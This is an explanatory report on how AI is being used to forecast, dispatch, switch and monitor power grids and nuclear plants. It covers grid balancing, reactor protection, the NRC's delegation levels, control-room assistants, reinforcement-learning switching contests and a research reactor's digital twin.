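# AI in the operation and security of power grids and nuclear plants: tampering, terrorism, assurance and human override

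## How grids and nuclear plants are run, and what is being handed to AI

A power grid is the network of generators, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that carries electricity to customers. A nuclear power plant supplies the grid by splitting uranium atoms to release heat, which makes steam that turns a generator. Computers have helped people run both for decades. Utilities, plant owners and governments are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learns patterns from data instead of following only the rules an engineer wrote for it. They want to use it to run these systems, which includes forecasting demand, scheduling generators and advising the control room, and to protect them against intruders, sabotage and flaws in their own software. A mistake in either job can damage machines, black out a region or shut down a reactor unnecessarily.

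### Keeping the grid in balance

Electricity is hard to store cheaply in large amounts. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains that generators must therefore produce it at the moment customers use it. Batteries are spreading but have not removed this constraint. Alternating current also spreads over every path between generators and customers rather than following one an operator chooses, so when one line goes out of service, its share moves at once onto the others.

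A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. The large generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. They speed up when generation exceeds demand and slow down when it falls short. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces the continent's reliability standards. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) likens frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. The whole interconnected grid shares one frequency. If a large generator in Kentucky fails, frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, according to staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Large swings in frequency can damage turbine blades, and at very low frequencies automatic equipment cuts off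 blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

Several mechanisms respond to such a loss, one after another. The spinning mass of the remaining machines immediately releases some of its stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Within seconds, governors, which work much like a car's cruise control, feed more steam or water to each turbine. This stops the fall but does not bring frequency back to 60 hertz. Central software called automatic generation control (AGC) restores it by signaling selected generators to raise or lower their output.

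AGC works from a number called the area control error, or ACE, which measures how far one operator's area is out of balance. Without the small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula that NERC gives is:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net flows out of the area, in megawatts. F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency. B, a negative number by convention, is the area's obligation to support frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. If an area has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, with B at −50 and the frequency slightly high at 60.01 hertz, the first term is −10 and the second adds 5, so ACE is −5. The area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though the grid as a whole is generating slightly too much. The software repeats this calculation at least every six seconds.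 Its only information about the grid comes from measurements, so a wrong meter reading can become a wrong instruction to a power station.

| Activity | Typical time scale | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | About a tenth of a second | Devices beside the equipment detect a fault and disconnect it |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds between signals, minutes to restore balance | Central software adjusts generators |
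| Dispatch | Minutes | Operators and their software set each plant's output for the next interval |
| Maintenance | Days or longer | Planners choose when to take equipment out of service |

Relays belong to the grid's protection system, the separate equipment that disconnects a line when a measured value passes a fixed limit. A relay that senses a short circuit opens a circuit breaker, often closes it again after a preset delay in case the fault has cleared, and locks it open if the fault remains. No person could do this fast enough, so engineers long ago gave the work to devices with fixed rules. AI is a more natural fit for the tasks further down the table, where people still forecast, compare options and choose.

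### Preparing for the next failure

Grid operators plan for equipment failures under the N-1 rule, which requires them to run the grid so that it can suddenly lose its most important single generator or line without overloading what remains. A line may therefore have to carry less power than it safely could, to leave room for the extra flow it would take on if a neighbouring line failed. The rule also determines how much generation operators keep in reserve. *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), from the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, explains that reserves are based on the largest loss of supply an area expects.

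After a failure, the rule applies again to the weakened grid. Operators must return it to normal limits as soon as possible, and within 30 minutes at most, so that it could survive the next-worst loss. According to FERC staff, most areas operate to withstand two or more simultaneous losses, for instance where two lines share towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

The blackout of 14 August 2003, the largest in North American history, began with failures of the kind operators plan for. A generating plant near Cleveland tripped on a hot day. A heavily loaded line in northern Ohio then sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and three more lines followed. The alarm system that should have alerted the control room had failed. For an hour and a half, operators tried to work out what was happening while power shifted onto lines that could not carry it. Relays, correctly protecting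 individual lines, disconnected those too. About 50 million people lost power. Nobody had a timely picture of the whole grid, so the operators could not tell that it could no longer withstand another failure.

### The control room's picture

That picture comes through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A SCADA system has a server in the control centre, communication links, and small computers at substations and other field sites. The server collects readings from each site in turn, displays them, raises alarms and sends commands back, such as an instruction to open a breaker. On the grid, each round of collection typically takes two to six seconds, so the readings NERC describes are always taken at slightly different times.

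They are imperfect in other ways as well. Meters have errors, messages go missing, and no utility measures everything. State estimation is the calculation that turns these readings into one consistent picture of the grid. In its textbook form, the software looks for the set of voltages x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

Here z_i is a reading, h_i(x) is what that meter should show if the grid is in state x, and σ_i is the meter's usual error. Accurate meters therefore count for more. The software can reject a reading that fits badly with the others. Operators then use the result to check the N-1 rule, simulating the loss of one component at a time to see whether anything overloads.

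SCADA is one example of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that measure and control physical equipment. OT differs from office information technology (IT) in ways that matter for AI. In its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts the typical life of an office component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, with some systems lasting more than 20. Unlike most office systems, a control system often cannot tolerate a reboot, and its owner may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Office security programmes tend to put confidentiality first, whereas OT programmes put safety first, then availability, and confidentiality last. Many older devices also lack the memory to run added security software. A learned model that needs frequent updates is poorly suited to equipment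 whose owner must test every change before installing it.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which arranges it in layers by distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the sensors and actuators, and level 1 is the local controllers that drive them. Level 2 is the SCADA systems and operator screens. Level 3 is the systems that supervise a whole site, including the databases of its past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

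Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, have mapped AI onto these layers in joint guidance. They place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3. Some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained models, for example to spot abnormal readings, and models at level 3 predict which machines will need repair. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are typically used at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data exported from the plant. Placement matters because a wrong answer on a business network usually has to get past a person, and often other software, before it can move a breaker, while a wrong output inside a local controller may affect equipment without any such check.

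The layers are also less separate than they used to be. FERC staff observe that control systems once stood alone, but companies have increasingly linked them to corporate networks and through those to the internet. Each link is a possible path for an attacker.

### Reactor control and reactor protection

Nuclear plants separate the task of adjusting power from the task of shutting down the reactor more strictly than grids separate control from shutdown. According to a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the control system produces the output operators want by withdrawing and inserting groups of control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The system can move the rods automatically, or an operator can control them manually.

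The protection system compares measurements with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down when one passes its limit, which engineers call a trip or scram. It does not choose the power level. The conditions that cause a trip, according to another NRC training manual, include excessive power, excessive pressure in the cooling circuit, and loss of the means to carry heat away. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

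One common design makes a shutdown hard to prevent. In plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, electrical power holds the control rods in place and the protection system cuts that power, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The rods then fall into the core and shut the reactor down, so a loss of holding power cannot block a shutdown. Boiling-water reactors use hydraulic pistons instead, and an automatic trip drives the rods fully in "within a handful of seconds", according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group.

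A nuclear plant's control system adjusts the reactor, while its protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when the plant needs it. Cooling matters because a reactor goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The protection system cannot raise the reactor's power or trade safety against output. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require designers to separate the two systems enough that protection can still work after a failure in the control system.

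This separation restricts the harm a bad control decision can do, whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI makes it. If the limits cover the situation and the protection system stays independent, the likely result is an unwanted shutdown and lost revenue. A grid has no equivalent single action that makes everything safe. Disconnecting a line protects that line but shifts its load onto neighbouring lines, which is how the 2003 blackout spread.

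### Two jobs and four levels of delegation

AI can help run the system by forecasting demand for power, working out which plant should supply it, and identifying transformers that need repair. It can also help guard the system by detecting signs of interference and weaknesses that an attacker could use. One tool can do both jobs. An anomaly detector, for example, models normal behaviour and raises an alarm when measurements depart from it. A worn bearing and a falsified reading may trigger the same alarm, so someone has to find out which caused it.

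Two AI systems that do the same job can have different amounts of authority. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 provides a useful scale for this, starting at level 0, where a plant uses no AI. The commission calls the levels "notional", meaning they are a way to think about oversight, not a licensing rule. It wrote them for nuclear activities, but they fit the grid just as well. (The NRC released another plan in September 2025, about AI in the agency's own work.)

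| Delegation level | Who decides | Energy example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | A person, with help from AI on matters that do not affect safety, security or control | A model estimates when a generator will next need repair |
| 2. Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out the AI's recommendation | A model suggests a way to relieve an overloaded line and an operator does the switching |
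| 3. Operation | The AI, under human supervision | Software charges and discharges grid batteries while an operator watches and can stop it |
| 4. Full autonomy | The AI, with no human intervention | A learned controller runs a small remote reactor unsupervised (proposed, not in service) |

The large step is from level 2 to level 3, because from level 3 up the system acts unless a person intervenes, rather than only after a person acts. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

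Autonomy in this sense differs from automation. A reactor protection system acts without human approval, but it falls outside the scale because engineers set both the limit and the response in advance. An autonomous system learns from data when to act and what to do. Engineers can check a fixed limit against a written rule, but for a trained model they also have to assess whether the training data resembled the conditions the plant will meet.

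### Why operators want to delegate

The first argument for handing more of this work to AI is that grids are complex to run. Wind and solar output changes with the weather. These sources connect through power electronics and do not naturally supply the inertia of a heavy spinning turbine. FERC staff also warn that a single fault can knock out many of them at once. Operators therefore have more to predict and sometimes less time to correct a mistake.

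Electricity demand is changing too. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of the transmission and distribution business, points to data centres, whose consumption follows computing work rather than the weather or time of day that forecasters have relied on. It argues that planners now face a mix of consumer and industrial choices that people cannot process unaided. AI is partly causing the growth in demand and is also proposed as a way to manage it. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is more confident that AI can help. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) credits these techniques with better real-time decisions and lower risks to reliability and equipment.

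Proponents also argue that skilled staff are scarce and that software can help them monitor more. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, says control-room staff face too much data and a growing mental load. The argument for using AI in security is that malicious software can act faster than an analyst can read an alert, so a defence that waits for approval may come too late. FERC staff add that threats can change faster than defences and that one cyberattack could affect several companies across the country at once.

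These arguments support different amounts of delegation. Too much data is a reason for better forecasts and advice, which levels 1 and 2 can supply while a person still makes the decisions. Only the need for speed is a reason to move towards level 3 or 4, and on the grid, relays that use no machine learning already carry out the fastest protective actions. Stewart and colleagues, who favour adoption, want fallback and manual arrangements for high-consequence uses such as autonomous protection. They also warn that their own remedy could leave people dependent on AI for a system they no longer understand.

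The main objection is that a learned model can fail in conditions its training did not cover, and in operational technology (OT) a wrong action moves physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own. They also say that operators "almost certainly should not" use large language models for safety decisions.

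## AI that forecasts, schedules and switches the grid

Most of the AI used on power grids today makes predictions that a person then acts on. Software that chooses and carries out actions runs mainly in simulators, or on small devices at the edge of the network, where a single mistake affects little power.

### Forecasting demand, weather and equipment failure

Some power stations need hours to start, so operators have to decide a day ahead which ones will run. They base the decision on forecast demand minus the expected output of wind and solar farms. A forecasting model uses past demand, the weather forecast and the calendar to predict demand for each coming hour. Engineers train it on historical records until its predictions come close to actual demand. Stewart and colleagues report that learned models now often beat classical statistical ones because they can capture nonlinear relationships.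 For example, demand may hardly change between a mild day and a warm one, then climb steeply once people turn on the air conditioning.

ERCOT has two such tools in service. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, in total and battery by battery. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their use at short notice. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. Seven models of different designs each make a forecast, and the tool averages the forecasts. For some extreme weather, a neural network built for sequential data adds another forecast. Staff consult the results on an internal web page and decide whether and how to act.

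This is a borderline case of level 1 on the NRC's scale, because a demand forecast can feed into the software that sets generators' output and so affect control. In ERCOT's electricity market, most of the pricing anomalies that staff analysed came from erroneous data entering the dispatch software, and some could stay hidden for more than six months. AI did not cause those errors, and ERCOT is building a machine-learning detector to find them sooner. But a bad forecast could enter the same software and also go unnoticed.

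Other models predict failures. Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, uses smart-meter data in Louisiana to find transformers that are close to failing, so that crews can replace them first. Stewart and colleagues repeat a report that the system has prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 outage minutes, or about 90 minutes for each. These figures are uncertain because nobody can observe an outage that did not happen. The report also attributes the savings to both early replacement and automatic rerouting of power, so it is unclear how much prediction contributed. Automatic rerouting would also put part of the system at level 3.

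Wildfire warning can also count as either forecasting or control, depending on whether a person decides how to respond to the warning. Utilities in California feed temperature and smoke readings to models that look for abnormal conditions near power lines. A high-risk result can trigger a change in protection settings or cut power to the line.

### Language-model assistants in the control room

An assistant that recommends an action belongs at level 2. One reason to use one is the amount of text that operators must know. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, counted 1,926 pages in NERC's reliability standards alone, not counting regional rules and each utility's own procedures. Their design, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), connects a large language model to those documents, live grid data and a simulator. They describe it as the first research effort to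 apply such models to decisions in a grid control room.

An operator types a question into eGridGPT, which also receives a stream of SCADA readings, state estimates and N-1 check results. Its language model drafts possible responses. Before the operator sees them, a digital twin, a simulation of the grid kept up to date with live measurements, tests each one, and the software passes on only the workable options. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communication link, which triggers another simulation. The software drops any option that would cause serious disruption, for instance by disconnecting a critical line. The operator chooses one of the remaining options and carries it out, because eGridGPT cannot act on the grid or bear legal responsibility.

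The simulation is needed because a language model can produce a fluent recommendation that would not work on a real grid. This check depends on the accuracy of the digital twin. A twin with a wrong line rating would pass an unsafe plan, and Stewart and colleagues identify good grid models as a current challenge in their own right. Simulation also cannot supply a good option that the language model never proposed.

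NREL's published test was much narrower than the design. A utility's real-time model and its planning model often give the same equipment different names, and matching them by hand takes weeks. NREL used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to match them in under a minute. For one past event, a simulation using the matched names closely reproduced the power flow and frequency in the real-time system's own case. The matching is useful clerical work that staff can check without time pressure. The test provides little evidence of how good the assistant's advice would be while lines are overloading.

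The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, was piloting a more modest assistant called Genie in 2025. CAISO's operators sift through many free-text reports of equipment outages, often under time pressure. Genie picks out the relevant terms, links each outage to weather and SCADA data, and summarises the likely effect on the grid. Southern California Edison has a chatbot that answers engineers' questions from its telecommunications manuals. It helps maintain the utility's data network and does not advise on power flows.

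ERCOT's list of potential uses is more ambitious and includes recommending load shedding, which means cutting off some customers in an emergency. In the same document, ERCOT warns that language models are probabilistic, which limits their reliability in critical applications.

### Learned shortcuts for optimal power flow

Every few minutes, dispatch software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading anything. Engineers call this calculation optimal power flow (OPF). In its simplest form, the software chooses the output P_i of each generator to

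minimise Σ c_i P_i

subject to Σ P_i = D and |F_l| ≤ F_l,max for every line l

Here c_i is the cost per megawatt-hour of generator i, D is total demand, F_l is the flow on line l and F_l,max is the maximum flow allowed on that line. The first condition is the power balance and the second sets the line limits. Fuller versions add generator limits, energy losses and the voltage equations of alternating current.

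Suppose generator A costs 20 dollars per megawatt-hour and generator B costs 50. All 100 megawatts of demand is next to B, and the line from A can carry at most 60 megawatts. The software should take as much as it can from A and the rest from B.

| Dispatch | From A (MW) | From B (MW) | Cost per hour | Line from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60 | 40 | $3,200 | At its limit |
| A learned model's answer | 63 | 37 | $3,110 | 3 MW over |
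| Answer with a 3 MW margin | 57 | 43 | $3,290 | 3 MW under |

The model's answer meets demand and appears to save 90 dollars an hour, but it does so by overloading the line. An error of 3 megawatts in 100 would be respectable in a forecast. In dispatch, the direction of the error matters because the cheapest answer is often right at a limit. Using too much power from the cheap generator breaks the limit, while using too little only wastes money. A model's average error is therefore a poor guide to whether its answers are safe to use.

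Engineers accept this difficulty for the sake of speed. They solve many examples with conventional software and train a neural network to reproduce the answers. The trained network then returns a dispatch almost at once. This speed matters most when the calculation also has to respect the N-1 rule. On a grid with 1,000 lines, the software would have to check the 999 remaining lines for each of 1,000 possible line failures, which makes almost a million limits. ERCOT says its own version of the calculation is so slow that it has to restrict what it studies in real time. It lists machine learning as a possible way to widen those studies, not as something it already uses.

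One way to prevent the overload is to leave a 3-megawatt margin, which would absorb an error of that size but cost 90 dollars an hour in this example. Researchers also try to prove in advance how large a network's errors can be. Stewart and colleagues describe hybrid designs in which the network proposes a dispatch and a physics-based check, or a simpler optimisation, verifies it. Calculating the flows that one dispatch would cause is much easier than finding the best dispatch, so these designs keep most of the network's speed. If the dispatch fails the check, conventional software has to solve the problem.

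A learned solver has level 2 authority if an operator reviews each dispatch, and level 3 if its answer goes straight to the generators.

### Reinforcement learning and the switching competitions

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by rerouting power. Within a substation, they can divide the connected lines, generators and customers between two metal conductors called busbars, which splits one junction into two and redistributes the current. Switching costs very little, whereas dispatch means paying an expensive generator to replace a cheap one. Choosing an arrangement is difficult because there are so many. A substation with six connections and two busbars has 2⁵, or 32, possible arrangements, and ten such substations together have more than a quadrillion.

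Reinforcement learning is one way to search such a large set. A program, called an agent, tries actions in a simulator and receives a score. Training makes high-scoring choices more likely. From 2019 to 2023, the French transmission operator RTE and its partners ran a series of contests for such agents, *Learning to Run a Power Network*. The first used a test grid with only 20 lines. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) found that even on this small grid, the best entries scored below an "oracle" that served as an upper bound. The oracle acted every two or three steps on average, far more often than the agents.

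The 2020 contest was much harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated network with more than 70,000 possible switching actions, as well as adjustable generators. Agents ran it in five-minute steps for a week at a time and failed as soon as any customer lost supply. One track added an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random moments. The other varied the share of renewable energy without telling the agents which mix they would face.

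Each agent ran 24 separate weeks, two from each month. An immediate blackout scored −100, and lasting as long as an agent that did nothing scored 0. Completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more for cutting operating costs. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks, averaging 59.26 against the opponent and 51.06 under changing renewables. Its agent generated variations of its own neural network and kept those that performed best, which added about 10 points near the end.

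Marot and colleagues, who organised the contest, call some of the winner's moves "seemingly super-human", but every agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks on the opponent track. Almost all of those weeks fell in winter, when high demand put the grid under most strain. On the renewables track, every agent failed to complete the same seven weeks, all with renewable shares of about 27 or 32 per cent. The training data had stopped at 30 per cent. No agent earned any of the points for lower costs.

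The contest results also gave little support for relying on learning alone. Every top-ten entry on both tracks ran simulations before acting, including those that used reinforcement learning. Second place on the renewables track, with 49.32 points, went to a simple expert system that simulated 200 well-chosen actions and picked the best, and an expert system came second again in 2021. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) finds the same mixture of expert rules, learning and simulation across the contest series, and notes that most successful methods acted only when the grid was in danger.

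*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) called the field still "in its infancy" and criticised researchers for partly adjusting their methods to particular competitions. The organisers had caught one case in 2020, when a team that did well on the practice weeks lost 10 points on the hidden ones. The competition rules were also looser than a control room's. An agent failed if customers lost power, but not if it left the grid unable to survive the next failure, which the N-1 rule forbids.

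Results have improved since, at least on small grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero to the 14-substation grid from the first contest. AlphaZero, known for mastering board games, explores possible sequences of moves before choosing one. When a line nears its limit, their agent simulates up to 250 continuations before acting.

| Agent | Share of the run survived, on average |
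|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learner (DQN) | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| Learner that adjusts generators (PPO) | 20.7% |
| Learner that switches substations (PPO) | 40.3% |
| Best version without look-ahead | 91.8% |
| Best AlphaZero version | 98.43% |

A trained agent can be worse than none. The basic learner at the top of the table blacked out the grid about ten times sooner than doing nothing would have. Looking ahead seems to explain much of the AlphaZero result, because a version that searched without learned guidance still survived about 90 per cent of the run. The best agent also had the simplest reward, which depended only on survival. A reward with several goals cut survival from 7,937 of 8,064 steps to 4,484.

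Zetto and colleagues say they deliberately chose a small grid to test designs before anyone tries larger ones. Real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. The 98.43 per cent also averages the best moments of four training runs, so it measures what the method can reach rather than how reliably it performs. Work on larger grids is under way. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes spreading the task over many parts of the network, and *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a framework that joins a language model to a reinforcement learner with safety constraints. Both are research designs, and neither puts AI in charge of a working transmission grid. Marot and colleagues expected the technique to lead to assistants for operators, which would bring it down to level 2.

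Emergency control leaves less room for that compromise. After a severe fault, there may be only seconds to disconnect the right customers and prevent a wider collapse. Today automatic equipment does this at preset thresholds. A learned controller could instead select how much to disconnect, and where, based on the state of the grid at that moment, but no operator would have time to review the choice. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) lists one such system, HADREC, which uses reinforcement learning for real-time emergency control. This approach requires the highest level of delegation in the rare, strained conditions where the competition agents did worst.

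### Batteries and rooftop solar

AI already has more freedom at the edge of the grid. A battery controller takes in electricity prices, forecasts and the amount of energy stored, and decides when to charge or discharge. Ignoring losses, the stored energy E changes over a period of length Δt according to

E_next = E + (charging power − discharging power) × Δt

and has to stay between zero and the battery's capacity. A battery holding 4 megawatt-hours cannot deliver 5 megawatts for an hour, and a simple program can catch a command that asks it to. Checking a switching action on a transmission grid means recalculating flows across the whole network. This may be one reason why owners have been readier to let software run batteries at level 3.

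Rooftop solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current and can also adjust the local voltage. Software can coordinate many inverters with the utility's own voltage equipment. According to Stewart and colleagues, these systems usually combine slower cloud software that plans the day ahead with faster software in local devices that makes small corrections. GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken all sell products that coordinate batteries, solar panels and flexible demand. Itron, which makes smart meters, announced in 2025 that it would add NVIDIA processors to an existing platform so that models could run at the meter itself. The platform has more than 13 million devices, but this is not the number of meters already running such models.

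Small devices matter more when they act together. Ten thousand home batteries of 5 kilowatts each amount to 50 megawatts, and if they share a controller, an error in it may affect them all. Their behavior can also be hard to predict. Some battery owners use AI to decide when to sell power, while ERCOT uses AI to predict how much energy the batteries will hold, so its forecasts depend partly on the decisions of other AI models. If the trading software changes its strategy, ERCOT's past data becomes less useful for forecasting.

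### What operators have put into service

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states. In October 2026, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that operators' discretion mattered more than ever. PJM does use a Google tool, HyperQ, to help review applications from developers who want to connect new power plants. HyperQ checks, for example, whether an applicant has shown control of the site, and flags gaps for staff. Khan writes that AI tools can also help PJM plan outages, improve forecasts and train operators, but describes only the application reviews as already under way.

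Studying connection requests has become a popular first use of AI, because the work is slow and a mistake does not immediately switch equipment on the grid. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, takes 18 to 27 months to study how a new plant would affect its network. It hopes that a tool from Hitachi and NVIDIA will cut this by up to 80 per cent, and it planned first pilots for the winter of 2025–26, with conventional studies still available for comparison. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same problem. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission, a programme through which the US Department of Energy is also paying for tools meant to support operators in real time.

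| Use | Delegation level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Battery and flexible-load forecasts (ERCOT) | 1 | In service by 2025 |
| Review of connection applications (PJM) | 2 | In service by 2026 |
| Coordination of batteries and rooftop solar | 3 | Commercial products on sale |
| Summaries of outage reports (CAISO) | 2 | Pilot in 2025 |
| Control-room adviser (eGridGPT) | 2 | Concept with one preliminary test, 2024 |
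| Faster optimal power flow (ERCOT) | 2 or 3 | Listed as a potential use, 2025 |
| Substation switching by reinforcement learning | 4 in simulation, 2 as an adviser | Research on test grids |

The industry may be less cautious about AI than announcements from large operators suggest. Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller utilities often face lighter regulation and have moved quickly to cloud software, probably including AI. These utilities tend to buy finished products, have few means to test them and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. Some could therefore be relying on learned models inside a vendor's product without having separately decided to adopt AI.

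Poor data holds back larger organisations too. ERCOT has vast archives but describes much of the data in them as incomplete, inconsistent, scattered and hard to access. It calls fixing this a top priority. Few of its staff are trained to build machine-learning tools. ERCOT also notes that data not previously treated as sensitive may need protection once a model uses it for critical decisions.

Utilities also struggle to trace what their AI has done. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, but that uneven results and outputs they could not audit discouraged wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. The lack of such a record is an inconvenience when AI sets maintenance priorities,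 but investigators would need one after a blackout.

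## AI in nuclear plants: document assistants, monitoring and reactor control

The first AI product offered to the whole US nuclear fleet is an assistant that searches the industry's enormous store of documents about its reactors. Monitoring software works closer to the reactor, comparing each sensor reading with the value predicted by a model. Control software goes further and changes the reactor's power. Researchers have tried this on a working reactor that produces only about enough power to run ten microwave ovens.

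### Assistants that search the records

In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for commercial nuclear plants across the United States. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its two tools. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from NRC guidance, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches the industry's records of past problems by meaning, so it can find relevant events described in different words. Companies including Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, tried both tools for six months. Atomic Canyon says the launch brings AI into everyday use, but the tools' availability to every plant does not mean that every plant relies on them yet.

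A related product, Neutron, applies the same kind of search to a single plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Atomic Canyon announced Neutron's installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in November 2024.

Neither product operates equipment. A wrong answer can affect the plant only through people, most likely through a document. Suppose an engineer asks how tightly to fasten the bolts on a replacement valve, and the assistant takes the figure from an outdated manual. The engineer copies it into a work order, a reviewer finds it plausible, and a technician tightens the bolts as instructed. The valve may start to leak months later. Review and testing after a repair are meant to catch such mistakes, whatever their source, but they work less well if the reviewer checks the figure by asking the same assistant. Omissions are harder to catch. If the assistant's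 search misses a report of the same type of valve failing at another plant, the engineer has no reason to suspect the report exists.

This route makes the tools hard to place on the NRC's scale of delegation. The same software belongs at level 1 when it answers a question about a training rule, but is closer to level 2 when its answer shapes work on a safety pump. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant and planned to pilot it later in 2026. Its users will often be dealing with faulty equipment and have less time to check an answer.

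One safeguard is to show the source beside the answer. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor in Indiana. The assistant shows each answer with the passages it came from and a record of the steps the software took. Staff can ask about the reactor's interlocks, for example, which block certain actions until set conditions hold. The assistant can also read live reactor data, so users may get answers about the reactor's current state as well as its manuals.

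### Comparing predicted and measured readings

Condition monitoring starts with live readings from the plant. Software cleans them, because the data contains gaps, noise and occasional impossible values. A model then predicts what each reading should be, given the plant's other readings. The software subtracts the prediction from the measurement and raises an alarm if the difference is too large, and an engineer decides how to respond.

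For example, a monitoring model might predict that a cooling pump's bearing should be at 65 °C, given the pump's speed and the room temperature, while the sensor reads 71 °C and the gap has been growing for two weeks. A fixed alarm set at 80 °C would not have sounded. An engineer can then check a second sensor. If it reads 65 °C, the first sensor is probably faulty and needs replacing. If it also reads 71 °C, the bearing may be wearing out, and the early warning gives plant staff time to decide whether to repair the pump now or watch it until the next planned outage.

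How large a difference is too large depends on how much the readings usually vary. The PUR-1 software uses a standard test:

g = (y − ŷ)² / S

Here y is the measured value, ŷ is the prediction and S is the usual variance of the gap between them. For a single signal, the software can raise an alarm when g exceeds 3.84. If the predicted power is 50.0 per cent, the sensor shows 50.6 and the gap typically has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, then g = 0.36 / 0.04 = 9, which triggers an alarm. A reading of 50.3 gives g = 2.25, which is below the threshold.

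The threshold of 3.84 produces a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal readings. At one reading a second, that is about 180 false alarms an hour from one signal, and PUR-1's controller handles more than 2,000 parameters. No operator could use a system with so many false alarms, so Theos and colleagues allow for a margin above the threshold and count how often alarms occur over time to distinguish a brief change of power from a lasting fault.

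Models also drift, meaning they lose accuracy as the real system moves away from the data they learned from. The Purdue team found that checking a model before use was not enough and that engineers have to reassess it against new data and retrain it when necessary. Retraining may teach the model to treat a fault as normal, for example if the new data includes two months of readings from a worn bearing that runs hot.

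### What a digital twin adds

A digital twin can estimate conditions where no sensor exists and forecast the effect of an action. At PUR-1, an operator planning to move a control rod can first use the twin to predict the result. Theos and colleagues reserve the word "twin" for a simulation that can also send commands back to the physical system, and call a copy that only receives data a "digital shadow". Nuclear sites usually use digital shadows because owners isolate their control networks.

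Detailed physics simulations are too slow for PUR-1's one-second control cycle. One simulation of how neutrons spread through its core originally took about two hours. The team cut the time to 18 minutes, ran about 2,500 simulations with the rods in different positions, and trained a neural network to reproduce the results almost instantly. This approach resembles the learned shortcuts for grid dispatch. The team then compared several parts of the twin with measurements, including some from gold foils placed at the edge of the core to absorb neutrons.

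| Prediction | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pool temperature, physics simulation | Earlier measurements | 1.37% |
| Neutron levels, physics simulation | Gold foils | 6.75% |
| Neutron levels, neural network | Physics simulation | 3.62% |
| Neutron levels, neural network | Gold foils | 17.81% |
| Reactor power, whole twin | Reactor's instruments | 9.2% |

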